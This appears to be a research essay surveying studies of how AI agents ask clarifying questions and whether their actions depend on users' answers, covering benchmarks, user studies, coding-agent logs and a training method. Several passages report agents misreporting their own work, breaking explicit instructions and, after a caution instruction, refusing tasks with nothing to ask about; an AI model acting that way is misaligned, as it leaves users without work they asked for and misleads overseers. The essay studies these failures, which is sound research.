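Terra asked on 1 of 28 tasks and succeeded on 23, so $g$ is 22/27, or 81%. An agent that guessed equally well but never asked would have scored 81%, almost the same as Terra's 82%, without any user answers to act on. If we count only the successes in which a reply or other evidence identified the item, Terra's rate falls to 7%, or 11% if we include the unclear case.

Terra guessed right too often for pure chance to explain it. Excluding one unclear task and those where a reply or other evidence settled the answer, it got 20 of 25 right. Someone choosing between two objects by coin toss would do that well about once in 500 attempts. The agents probably have a sense of which object people usually mean, and that object tends to be the benchmark's answer. This helps most users, but a user who wanted Russell Stover would still get Trolli.

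Researchers could remove the benefit of guessing by running each task twice, with a different object as the right answer each time. Everything before the agent's first question would stay the same. With two possible objects, an agent that never asks chooses the first with the same probability $p$ in both versions, so its average success rate is at most

$$\frac{p + (1-p)}{2} = 50\%$$

An agent would have to use the reply to score reliably above that.

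The agents had a lot to gain from asking. When the request stated in words exactly what the user wanted, DeepSeek completed all 28 tasks, twice as many as with the ambiguous requests. Some of that gain came from not having to interpret video, so the doubling overstates how much a reply would help.

In longer tasks that combined ambiguous requests with other changes, Gemini got a reply on 26 of 68 occasions and DeepSeek on 9. One user wanted a spare preparation tool as well as salad ingredients. DeepSeek added a cutting board without asking. Gemini asked, received a description that pointed to the scale behind the cutting board, and added a scale. The reply probably changed Gemini's choice, since a cutting board was an obvious guess.

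### Committing too early

These agents settled on one reading of a request while others were still possible. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) found that language models often do this in ordinary conversations and then struggle to use information they receive later.

The researchers took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing Python functions, querying databases and solving maths problems, and split each into pieces. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he will take to have 60. In the split version, the first message contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give the rate at which he makes snowballs, the number he needs and the rate at which they melt, one at a time. A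 model that answers before it receives the melting rate will get three hours. The right answer is five, because 8 of the 20 snowballs he makes each hour are lost to melting.

Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each of three forms: the original, the instruction split into pieces and listed in a single message, and the same pieces sent one per message. In the last form, a simulated user chose a piece that fitted the conversation and revealed it whether or not the model had asked for it. The conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the user had no pieces left.

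Giving models the split instructions in a single list preserved 95% of the original performance on average, so splitting them lost little information. Revealing the pieces one at a time cut performance by 39%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the test, fell from 97% to 44% on database queries.

The models lost more consistency than ability. Laban and colleagues measured ability by the 90th percentile of the ten scores for each instruction, and consistency by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. The 90th percentile fell by 16%, while the gap more than doubled, to about 50 points. A model given the same facts could therefore succeed in one conversation and fail badly in the next.

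Laban and colleagues attribute much of the loss to early answers. On the coding and maths tasks, models that first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation scored 31 on average, compared with 64 for those that waited until the last fifth. Part of this difference may be an artefact. A correct answer ends the conversation, so if the researchers divided each conversation into fifths by its actual length, a correct first attempt would always fall in the last fifth.

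A further test with two models gives better evidence. In one condition, the user's last message repeated every piece. In another, each message repeated everything from the earlier ones.

| Score (average over four tasks) | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, with everything repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
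| One piece per message, with everything so far repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Repeating everything at the end recovered about half of the loss, so the models had evidently failed to use some of the information they already had. But GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than when it got the same pieces in a single message with no earlier conversation. The user had just repeated the facts, so forgetting can't explain this gap. The most likely cause is the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers. The models also seem to have been patching old attempts, since their successful programs from split conversations were 27% longer than those written from complete instructions.

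In this experiment, the split conversations supplied information without the model asking for it, and nobody had told the model to expect more. An agent that stops to ask, by contrast, has at least noticed a gap and held back its answer. Early commitment is therefore a poor explanation for the errors on PACIFIC, where the models asked before they answered. It better explains errors by agents that start work on a guess and ask later. This can happen in a short conversation, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became less reliable even when the researchers split the instructions into just two messages.

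Agents that act on websites can also commit to a choice by carrying it out. Chen and colleagues found that agents succeeded less often when a changed request arrived after they had finished than when it arrived during their work. Success fell from 90% to 82% for Terra, from 73% to 53% for DeepSeek and from 45% to 30% for Kimi K2.6. The late change also left the agents fewer steps, which may explain some of the drop.

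An early choice did less harm if it was right. Across the six models, 72% of runs succeeded when the agent had already satisfied the original request before new information arrived, and 65% succeeded when it had selected nothing yet. When it had made a wrong or incomplete selection, only 9 of 46 runs (20%) succeeded. Difficult tasks probably cause both wrong selections and failures, so the selections may not explain the whole gap. The pattern still matches what Laban and colleagues found.

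### Newer models

The models in the original experiment date from 2025 or earlier. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports on tests that Laban's team ran on newer models. The average loss shrank only from 39% to 33%, though some models lost just 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

Handa and Azad (2026) found a smaller loss in an independent experiment, reported in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*. They split up 750 questions that each require several facts, such as who created a certain show and also voices a certain character, and gave them to ten models in 1.5 million simulated conversations. When the models answered from memory, splitting the questions lowered the average score from 23.0 to 19.0 out of 100, a loss of 17%. But the score fell by 2.5 points even when the models got all the pieces in one message, so rewording the questions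 accounted for more of the loss than spreading them over several turns.

When the models could also search a collection of documents, the average loss was 11.7%. Some of this loss came from searches that went wrong because the user had worded the question differently. But even when the search found every needed document in both versions, models scored 11.6 points lower in the split conversations. The models failed to use evidence they had, though the rewording may also account for part of this gap.

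Of the newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest but lost 5.4 points on average when the questions were split, while Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7. Gemma's results still became much less consistent from run to run.

Training can remove most of the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reproduced a drop of at least 31%, then recovered 75% to 100% of it by training models to handle instructions split across several messages. One model's accuracy on database queries rose from 38.5% to 82.2%. The models evidently could combine facts from separate messages, but didn't do so reliably before training. Training also worsened the smallest model's results on complete instructions.

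## Changing what the user says while the task stays the same

To test whether an agent's actions depend on what the user says, a researcher has to change the user's words and keep everything else the same. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues did this in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, using claims that the agent could check. Spreading the same facts over several messages instead tests whether a model can combine them.

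### "It is empty"

In one task, a user asks an agent to delete the folder "Q3 Drafts" and adds, "It is empty." The record the agent looks up lists 0 items in one version and 1 in the other. Two more versions use the same records but leave out "It is empty." Fifteen other tasks follow the same pattern, such as a request to close a customer's account because the customer has no unpaid invoices. The agent can't undo the action, and its only standing instruction is a sentence describing its role.

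Zhao and colleagues ran 31 models on these tasks, with 80 runs per model in each condition. Their main results cover the 27 models that acted in at least 80% of runs when the user's claim was true.

| How often the agents acted | Record shows no items | Record shows one item | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User says "It is empty" | 94.6% | 27.8% | 66.8 |
| User makes no claim | 83.5% | 66.6% | 16.9 |

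The claim widened the gap by about 50 points on average, and the gap grew for 26 of the 27 models. Choosing models that acted reliably on true claims may have raised the first figure in the table a little. Across all 31 models, the gap widened by 45 points.

The folder, the tools and the instruction were the same with and without the claim, so the claim must have caused the difference. With the claim, the agents acted more often when the record agreed with the user and much less often when it didn't, so they were comparing the two. If they had considered only the record, they would have acted equally often in both rows, and if they had simply believed the user, they would have acted more often in both columns. The claim also led them to look more closely. When there was an item, they opened the list of contents in 42% of runs, up from 13% without the claim.

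The 66.6% in the bottom row isn't an error rate, because "delete the folder" is a complete instruction, and an agent that deletes a folder with one file in it has followed it. Adding "It is empty" changes what the agent should do, because it suggests that the user doesn't know about the file. The change in behaviour was therefore an improvement, though the agents still went ahead in 28% of the runs where the user was wrong.

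The newest models in the study (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) acted in every run when the claim was true and in none when it was false. Zhao and colleagues didn't run these three models without the claim, so we can't tell how much of the models' caution came from the user's words. The models might have stopped at the unexpected item anyway.

### "There is only one"

A similar claim had the opposite effect in another set of tasks. A user asks the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and the search returns one reservation but gives a count of two. In some runs, the user adds that there is only one. The count contradicts this as plainly as the item count contradicts "It is empty", but 18 models that acted reliably on a single record went ahead 78% of the time when the user made the claim and 65% of the time when the user didn't. The 95% interval for the increase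 is 3 to 24 points. Across all 31 models, the increase was 7 points and could be due to chance.

The effects on individual models were much larger than these averages. Adding the claim reduced the share of runs in which GLM-4.7 opened the second reservation from 79% to 5%, and raised the share in which it cancelled one from 9% to 95%. Llama 4 Scout changed in the opposite direction, acting in 73% of runs without the claim and 9% with it. These effects would nearly offset each other in an average of the two models.

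Zhao and colleagues suggest that the older models check a claim about the record they are going to act on, but trust a claim about any other record unless they can see that record. The three newest models opened both reservations in every run and never cancelled either, whether or not the user made the claim. They were right not to let the claim change their decision, because they still didn't know which reservation the user meant.

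### From claims to answers

A claim the user volunteers differs from an answer to a clarifying question in three ways that could affect whether the agent uses it. First, the agent reads the claim with the request, before it has made a plan, and models tend to use facts better when they get them at the start. Second, a tool can check the claim, whereas answers to clarifying questions are often about what the user wants, which no tool can look up. Third, an agent that asks a question has detected that something is missing. It may be ready to use the answer, or it may already have settled on a plan and be asking only as a routine step.

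The folder experiment also compares making a claim with making no claim, rather than with making a different one. A swap would replace "It is empty" with "It has one old draft in it." The agent should then delete the folder containing one item, because the user knows about the draft.

Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes closer to testing the effect of the user's answers. They took 87 retail tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, and added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the one making the request, so the agent has to find out which account is the right one. With the original instructions, the simulated user usually knows only the name and zip code. In a second set of runs, an added sentence in the instructions gives the user a street address to provide if the agent asks for it.

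When the lookup returned both accounts, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 2 of 40 tasks with the original user and 17 with the user who knew the address. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 9 with the original user and 19 with the other. Thirteen older models improved less, from 44% to 50% of tasks. Only the extra sentence had changed, so being able to get a useful answer evidently helped the newest agents.

Opus still completed far fewer tasks than the 36 it completed when there was only one customer, probably because it often didn't ask for the street. When the lookup showed part of each street address, which made it obvious what to ask, Opus completed 35 tasks with the same user, so it could evidently use the address once it had it.

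### One request with several meanings

The street-address experiment compares having an answer with not having one. To test whether different answers lead to different results, researchers can pair one request with several intended meanings. This would also expose the lucky guesses that Chen and colleagues found. Some datasets already contain such pairs. In AmbigQA, a collection of factual questions, ambiguous questions have three meanings on average, according to *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026).

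*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) turned datasets of this kind into a benchmark of conversations. The model sees only the ambiguous question and can ask up to five clarifying questions before it answers. A simulated user replies according to one of the meanings, chosen at random with equal probability. For example, if the question could be about a male or a female contestant, the user would say which.

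A model that ignores the replies can't average more than 50%, so from any higher score we can calculate a minimum for how much its answers depend on them. Suppose there are two meanings, $z_1$ and $z_2$, with correct answers $a_1$ and $a_2$. The success rate is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(a_1 \mid z_1) + P(a_2 \mid z_2)\right]$$

The model can give only one answer, so $P(a_2 \mid z_2)$ is at most $1 - P(a_1 \mid z_2)$. Substituting this into the equation gives

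$$D = P(a_1 \mid z_1) - P(a_1 \mid z_2) \ge 2S - 1$$

Here $D$ is the same kind of difference as in the archive example, but for a whole conversation instead of a single reply. With more than two meanings, the limit applies to the average over all pairs of meanings. The last column of the table shows this limit applied to some of Ta and colleagues' results.

| Model | Questions per conversation | Success | Minimum average difference (points) |
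|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.4 | 83.9% | 68 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.1 | 79.5% | 59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.2 | 79.3% | 59 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (with reasoning) | 1.1 | 73.2% | 46 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash (without reasoning) | 1.0 | 63.9% | 28 |
| K2-V2 | 0.002 | 39.1% | 0 |

K2-V2 almost never asked questions and scored about as well as guessing would. The others must have used many of the replies. This is good evidence that language models can change their answers based on what the user says, as long as the scoring didn't accept answers that covered several meanings at once. But the models only had to name the right answer, which is much easier than following a preference across dozens of actions.

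Ta and colleagues also tested models with users who were vague or contradicted themselves. With contradictory users, Qwen 3.5 Flash (with reasoning) asked 2.3 questions per conversation instead of 1.1, and its success rate fell from 71% to 67%. Llama 4 Maverick also asked more questions, but its success rate stayed at 77%. Unreliable replies evidently affected how many questions these models asked more than how often they succeeded. But the averages include all conversations, so they don't show what a model did after a particular false reply.

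With agents that use tools, it is harder to tell what the replies contributed. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, recorded whether an agent had drawn out everything the user left unsaid before it succeeded. Letting an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro ask questions raised its success on retail tasks from 50% to 68%. But the share of runs in which it learned everything and succeeded rose only from 28% to 31%. Most of the gain therefore came from runs in which the agent still lacked some information. Partial answers may have been enough, or the agent may have guessed well.

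In one example from *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), the effect of a clarification depended on when it arrived. The request was for data in a format suitable for spreadsheets, and without further information all three models produced JSON, a format meant mainly for programs. The researchers inserted a clarification that the user wanted CSV, a simple table format, at different points in the run. When it came a tenth of the way through, the agent produced CSV from the start. At the halfway point, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions and start again. When it came nine-tenths of the way through, all three had already finished in the wrong format. The researchers chose when to insert the clarification, so it wasn't a reply to a question the agent had asked.

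### How to swap an answer

No published experiment appears to have stopped a current agent at its own clarifying question, swapped the user's answer and compared the agent's final actions. The tools for doing so exist. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, save the complete state of a customer-service conversation before each user message. They then change one message and let the agent continue from there. Their aim is to find failures cheaply, so the new message is worded differently but has the same intent as the old one. A test of dependence would change the intent too:

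1. Choose tasks in which the user could plausibly give at least two answers, each leading to a different end state that a program can check. Both answers must fit everything the user has already said.
2. Run the agent until it asks a question. Save the conversation, the files, the state of every tool and any hidden reasoning that the agent carries forward.
3. Write each answer in several ways, with similar lengths and tones.
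4. Restore the saved state, insert one answer and let the agent finish. Repeat this many times for each answer.
5. Compare the difference between answers with the difference between two batches of runs that got the same answer.

The third step matters because wording alone can change how a conversation goes. Nakash and colleagues found that replies less similar to the original were followed by less similar conversations, even though the replies were meant to have the same intent. If an agent's behaviour varies as much between two wordings of "keep it" as between "keep it" and "delete it", the meaning of the answer has no clear effect. A person should also check that the inserted replies mean what they are supposed to. A language model judged that 28% of the original messages from Nakash and colleagues' simulated users missed the intent of the task, as did 25% of the rewritten ones.

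Turns in which the agent asks only one question are the best place to start. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) describes agents that ask several questions at once and then lose track of which reply answers which question. That would also be a failure to use an answer, but with a different cause from ignoring it.

With two possible end states, the comparison in the last step is a difference between two percentages. With more, a researcher can use the total variation distance:

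$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_b \left|P(b \mid y_1) - P(b \mid y_2)\right|$$

Here $b$ is an end state and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers. $T$ is 0 if both answers lead to the same mix of end states and 1 if they never lead to the same end state. In a finite sample, $T$ will usually be above 0 even when the answers make no difference, so the researcher needs a baseline. They can get one by shuffling the runs between the two answers at random and recalculating $T$. In the archive example, with 18 deletions after "delete it" and 3 after "keep it", shuffling would produce a gap that large about three times in a million. With 12 and 11 deletions, every shuffle would produce a gap at least as large, because 23 deletions can't be divided equally.

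A researcher learns more from testing many questions a few times each than from testing one question exhaustively. Testing 100 questions, with two answers to each and 10 runs per answer, would take 2,000 continuations, enough to estimate the average difference for those questions to within about 4 points. The researcher should also report the spread across questions, since the average could hide a few questions whose answers the agent always ignores.

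Two more conditions would make the results easier to interpret. In one, the user says "I don't know", which shows what the agent does by default. In the other, the agent continues from the saved point without asking. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison in training. It compares the scores of runs that ask a particular question with those of runs that continue from the same point without asking it, for a user with the same goal. This comparison shows whether asking improved the outcome, while swapping the user's answer shows whether the agent's actions depended on it.

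### When an agent should not follow an answer

A swap test needs a correct outcome for each answer, and sometimes that outcome is to stop. If the user replies "Delete it, it's empty" and the folder contains a file, the reply combines a request with a mistaken belief. The agent should point out the file and ask again. Zhao and colleagues propose a general rule that before acting, an agent must confirm each assumption behind the action or have the user settle it. If the action can be undone, the agent may instead act and tell the user about the doubt while there is still time to undo it. The user still makes the final decision and can have the folder deleted even after learning about the file.

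Agents often accept mistaken statements without checking them. In *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance* (2025), eleven models typically went along with misleading statements from users or tools 20% to 40% of the time. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) lists a similar failure, in which an agent accepts a user's vague description of a device although it has a tool that could check the device. A user's belief deserves even less weight when it comes with no new evidence. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tests this with simulated patients who tell a model which illness they think they have, either the correct one or an invented one, but add no symptoms. Other patients only ask a neutral question, which helps show how much the model's diagnoses change simply because the conversation continues.

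An agent can also ask about a problem and then act on an answer that doesn't resolve it. In the τ-bench experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol changed the wrong customer's records 14 times after raising a doubt about the account with the user. In ten cases, the user's reply couldn't have distinguished the two accounts. In the other four, the user told the agent to continue with an account that the agent had wrongly described as verified.

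The 13 older models made a different mistake when the lookup returned both accounts. They changed the wrong account 67 times after raising a doubt, and in 64 of those cases the user had given a detail from the wrong account or confirmed the agent's choice. Users without an email address to give often picked one from a list the agent had shown them. The agents followed the users' answers, but they had asked in a way that let users guess. Asking for a street address the user already knew would have been safer than offering a choice. Zhao and colleagues changed the lookup so that it returned an account only if the street matched. With users who knew their street, the older models then completed 66.5% of tasks and never changed the wrong account. They completed 66.0% when there was only one customer.

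Agents should also be able to distinguish the user's answer from other text that arrives while they wait, since *ASPI* found them more susceptible to hostile instructions when seeking clarification.

Telling agents to be careful can make them refuse too often. Zhao and colleagues added an instruction to stop and ask if several records matched or if a record contradicted the user. On the tasks with matching reservations, 7 of 36 older models became more selective, acting when there was one match but much less often when there were two. Another 16 acted in at most a quarter of runs even when only one record matched, which left nothing to ask about.

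## How being asked affects the user

A clarifying question also affects the person who answers it. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people examine an assistant's advice less carefully after it asks them what they want.

In the study, 180 people recruited online each worked through three of six everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds, finding an apartment in Chicago or planning a night in New York. Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a matter of taste. For example, a smart lock had to be installed within a week, but the person could fit it themselves or pay someone to do it.

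Half the participants got recommendations straight away. The assistant asked the other half about their preferences on two of the three parts, and its recommendations followed their answers. For any part it hadn't asked about, the software picked one of the two options at random. Everyone received one recommendation that met all the requirements and two that each broke one of them. Someone who wanted to fit the lock themselves might read that doing so would be free, but the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the mistake by comparing them with the recommendation.

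| Average result | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time reading the recommendation | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Time evaluating it afterwards | 81.0 s | 60.4 s |
| Accepted unchanged, no mistake | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, one mistake | 39% | 52% |
| "Understood" my requirements and preferences (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The two groups differed by 0.54 standard deviations in reading time, 0.42 in evaluation time and 0.38 in how often they accepted a recommendation unchanged, which are small to medium effects. Reading time is the better evidence of less careful checking, because evaluation time includes writing requests for changes, and people who had answered questions wrote fewer of them. Their general trust in the assistant was not measurably higher.

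Some of the extra acceptance is a benefit of asking. People asked for a different option because of taste on 11% of recommendations, down from 19%, presumably because the recommendations suited them better. But people who had answered questions also accepted more of the faulty recommendations.

### Less checking where the assistant had asked

Some mistakes were in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, and others were in the part it hadn't.

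| Where the mistake was | Left the faulty paragraph unchanged | Named the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant asked no questions | 57% | 38% |
| In the part it hadn't asked about | 59% | 37% |
| In a part it had asked about | 72% | 23% |

The first two rows are nearly identical, so answering questions about other parts made little difference to whether people caught a mistake. People missed more mistakes in the parts the assistant had asked about. The 13-point gap between the last two rows is imprecise, since the reported effect size implies a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 25 points.

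Personal taste can't explain much of the gap. Some people may have wanted to change the paragraph about the remaining part because it used a randomly chosen option they didn't like, but the difference in how often people named the mistake was just as large.

Zheng and colleagues offer two main explanations, and think both contribute. One is that a completed exchange makes the matter feel settled. In ordinary conversation, people ask and answer questions until they think they understand each other well enough to continue, and an assistant's question may give the same impression. The other is that users skim a paragraph that reflects their own choice because it looks well considered. Zheng and colleagues add that people who had answered questions already knew the topics and could read faster, but familiarity alone wouldn't explain why these people left more mistakes in place.

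The experiment can't separate the two main explanations because the assistant always followed the answers it received. It would help to add a group that states its preferences on a form before the conversation and gets a matching recommendation without being asked any questions. A second added group would answer the assistant's questions but get a recommendation based on random choices. If people in this second group still overlooked more mistakes in the parts they had been asked about, the asking and answering itself would be responsible.

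The second group would also show what people do when an assistant ignores their answer, which the experiment did not test. Every faulty recommendation got a fixed requirement wrong but followed the stated preference. People might quickly notice if an assistant told them to hire an installer after they had said they wanted to install the lock themselves. Participants also had nothing at stake, and someone who has to use the lock might check more carefully. The recommendations were only about 200 words long, and someone reviewing hours of an agent's work might check less.

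### The cost of an unused answer

An agent that asks a question and ignores the answer does more than waste the user's time if the user then checks that part of the work less carefully. Suppose an assistant that asks nothing about a certain point gets it wrong in 20 of 100 tasks. If users leave 59% of those mistakes in place, about 12 survive. Now the assistant asks about that point but makes just as many mistakes. Users leave 72% of them in place, and about 14 survive. Asking reduces the number of surviving mistakes only if

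$$\frac{e_{\text{ask}}}{e_{\text{no}}} < \frac{0.59}{0.72} \approx 0.82$$

where $e_{\text{no}}$ is the error rate on that point without a question and $e_{\text{ask}}$ is the rate with one. The question has to prevent at least 18% of the mistakes just to make up for the weaker checking. A decorative question prevents none.

This calculation assumes that users relax as much as they did in the experiment, where the assistant did use their answers. The risk is therefore greatest when an agent appears to have used an answer but hasn't. For example, an agent might reply "Understood, I'll keep the archive," then delete it anyway and leave this out of its summary. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 16,118 cases from real coding sessions in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. In 23% of them, the agent had misreported its own work,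 for example by claiming success too early.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants run extra checks on the parts of a task they have asked about. For example, an agent that asks who will install the lock could recheck the delivery date against the deadline before it answers. This seems better than asking the user to confirm once more, because another exchange could easily make the matter feel settled.

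### What records of real use contain

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of coding-agent logs from developers who agreed to publish them. By September 2026 it held almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user messages.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. They pushed back after about 46% of their prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. This last figure is approximate because a language model labelled the messages, and its labels for pushback matched those of human annotators in 79 of 100 cases. The figure also includes users who changed their minds.

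Anthropic found the opposite in its own data, where Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. The two studies cover different users and may count questions differently. Baumann and colleagues appear to count uses of a dedicated question tool, which would miss questions the agent writes as ordinary text.

These figures describe turns in general. Baumann and colleagues give no separate figure for what users do after the agent asks them a question, though their data would allow someone to calculate it. In a different setting, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) compared a health assistant that asks for context with an ordinary one, and its results suggest that questions steer what people say. Users of the first more often supplied the detail it asked for, such as whether a rash itched, while users of the ordinary one more often volunteered other information,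 changed the subject or left early.

Even a complete log of questions and answers can't establish whether an agent would have acted differently if a user had answered differently, because it contains only the answer each user gave. Comparing users who gave different answers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent ignores every reply about deleting archives, but correctly guesses what the user wants from the folder's contents in 80% of cases. It will delete the archive for 80% of the users who said "delete it" and 20% of those who said "keep it". The deletion rates would differ by 60 percentage points because the user's answer and the agent's guess both depend on the folder's contents, even though changing the answer would not have changed what the agent did.

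Some failures are still visible in a log, such as when a user answers "keep it" and the agent deletes the archive. Tang, Chen and colleagues found that breaking an explicit instruction was the most common kind of problem in their sessions, at 38% of cases. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after users had told them to stop.

But their method finds a problem only if the user objects to it in the conversation. If being asked makes people check less, an agent that asks many questions could get fewer complaints while making just as many mistakes. Anyone using complaints to judge whether questions help would then overrate that agent. SWE-chat has a related gap because users never publish the log of a session whose work they abandon entirely.

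### Replaying a session with a simulated user

Researchers can get more from these logs by replaying a session with a different agent, but the user's recorded messages soon stop making sense. For example, a user who complained that the first agent saved its changes too early would have no reason to complain to an agent that waited. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) deals with this problem by building a simulated user from each recording.

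Language models first read the recording and list what the user wanted, what would satisfy each wish, and what led the user to raise or drop it. In one session, a developer wanted a command to print its help text whenever someone left out the option that says what to explain. A later review suggested adding a hint to explain why the help appears, and the developer asked for that too. The simulated user therefore requests the hint only if a review in the new session suggests it. After each of the agent's turns, the simulator does three things:

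1. It judges which wishes the agent has satisfied and whether anything has happened that would prompt a new one.
2. It updates its list of wishes.
3. It writes the next message, imitating the real user's length, punctuation and manners.

Kim and colleagues tested the simulator on 89 sessions by giving it the conversation up to each real reply and asking for the next message. A language model rated how closely each simulated message matched the real reply in content and style. The simulator scored 53 out of 100 for single replies and 45 for three in a row. The best competing simulator, which works from a script of the user's recorded messages, scored 51 and 40. Another language model, shown a real and a simulated reply side by side, picked out the real one about 70% of the time.

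Sixteen users of coding agents supplied their own sessions and read the simulator's versions of their replies. They marked 49% as "Sounds like me", 38% as "Partly" and 13% as "Not like me". Five found the simulated replies too formal or wordy. In 52% of the replays that the researchers checked, the simulator asked for something the real user had never requested.

The simulator does respond to the agent's actions. Kim and colleagues replayed each session with an agent told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to, and with one told to avoid them. The second agent did better in 52 sessions and worse in 23, counting both the goals it met and the number of messages the user had to send.

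### Missing answers

Testing whether an agent's actions depend on the user's answer requires the reverse of such a replay, in which the agent stays the same and the answer changes. The simulator won't give a different answer on its own, because it follows only the recorded user's goals. If the real user said "keep the archive", the simulated user will try to keep it in every replay.

Questions that never came up in the recording are a further difficulty. The simulator has no evidence of what the user would have said, so an agent that asks a better question than the original agent did may learn nothing from it. The scoring also discourages questions:

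$$\text{score} = s \times \frac{n_{\text{real}}+1}{n_{\text{sim}}+1}$$

Here $s$ is the share of goals met, and $n_{\text{real}}$ and $n_{\text{sim}}$ are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. If the real user sent five messages and an extra question from the new agent adds a sixth message, the score is multiplied by 6/7. The answer must then raise the share of goals met by one-sixth, for instance from 60% to 70%, to keep the score from falling.

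A researcher could adapt the method by editing the list of wishes. For example, they could change "the archive still exists" to "the archive is gone" and have the simulator write the corresponding reply in the user's style. They would also have to change the later wishes and the scoring goals, since the user may have asked for other things only because the archive still existed. A person would need to check that the user could plausibly have given the new answer.

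SWE-chat records 8,601 uses of the question tool, which can present the user with a set of options. When it does, each option the user didn't choose is a plausible alternative answer, because the agent itself proposed it. The log also records the agent's edits, which Baumann and colleagues already use to reconstruct how files changed during a session. A researcher could rebuild the project as it stood when the agent asked, then run the answer-swapping test with the chosen option and a rejected one. Rebuilding everything else is harder, because the agent may have relied on installed software or outside services that the log doesn't preserve. The original model may also no longer be available, in which case the test would measure how a newer agent responds to an older agent's question.

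## InfoPO, which rewards answers that change the next action

Masking can also be used to train agents. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) hides each reply after the fact and computes how much less likely the agent's next action would have been without it. The larger the drop, the more reward the question earns. A question whose answer makes no difference should earn nothing, but because of how InfoPO hides the reply, it can earn more than a useful one.

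### Comparing a group of attempts

InfoPO is a form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. Kong and colleagues built on a common version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times and training compares the scores. The learning signal for attempt $i$, called its advantage, is

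$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is the attempt's score, $\bar{R}$ is the average score in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. If the advantage is positive, training raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) that the agent wrote in that attempt. If it is negative, training lowers it. Suppose an agent makes five attempts, and one succeeds with a score of 1 while the others score 0. The average is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so the success gets an advantage of 2 and each failure gets −0.5.

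*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) points out that every turn of an attempt gets the same advantage. Suppose an agent asks whether to delete the archive, is told to keep it, does so, and then fails because it deletes the wrong temporary files. Training makes the sensible question less likely along with the mistake. If the agent asks a pointless question in another attempt and succeeds anyway, training makes that question more likely. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) makes the same objection to rewards that arrive only at the end of a conversation. Over many attempts these errors should average out, because useful questions turn up more often in successes. But each attempt requires a whole conversation with a simulated user, so running enough of them takes a lot of computation.

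A group in which every attempt gets the same score teaches the model nothing, since *CIGPO* (2026) notes that all the advantages are then zero. This happens a lot with hard tasks. Kong and colleagues found it in 31% to 42% of groups at the start of training on two of their benchmarks. On the third, τ²-Bench, the share was 76% to 81%. (τ²-Bench is a successor to τ-bench in which the customer can sometimes operate tools too.)

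### Scoring the same action twice

InfoPO adds a reward for each turn, which it computes after the attempt is over:

1. The agent works through the task with a simulated user, and the program records everything.
2. For each turn that has a reply and a later action, the model rereads the conversation up to the reply. The program notes the probability the model gives to each token of the action it took next.
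3. The program replaces the reply with "No information found." and notes the probabilities of the same tokens again.
4. The reward is the average difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities.

In symbols, the reward for turn $t$ is

$$r_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big[\log \pi(y_k \mid h_t, o_t, y_{<k}) - \log \pi(y_k \mid h_t, \varnothing, y_{<k})\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's policy, the probabilities it gives to what it might write next. The next action consists of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_L$, and $y_{<k}$ are the tokens before $y_k$. The history up to the reply is $h_t$, the reply is $o_t$ and the placeholder is $\varnothing$. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

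Scoring a fixed action needs no new conversation, which keeps the method fairly cheap. Training took about 1.63 times as long on average.

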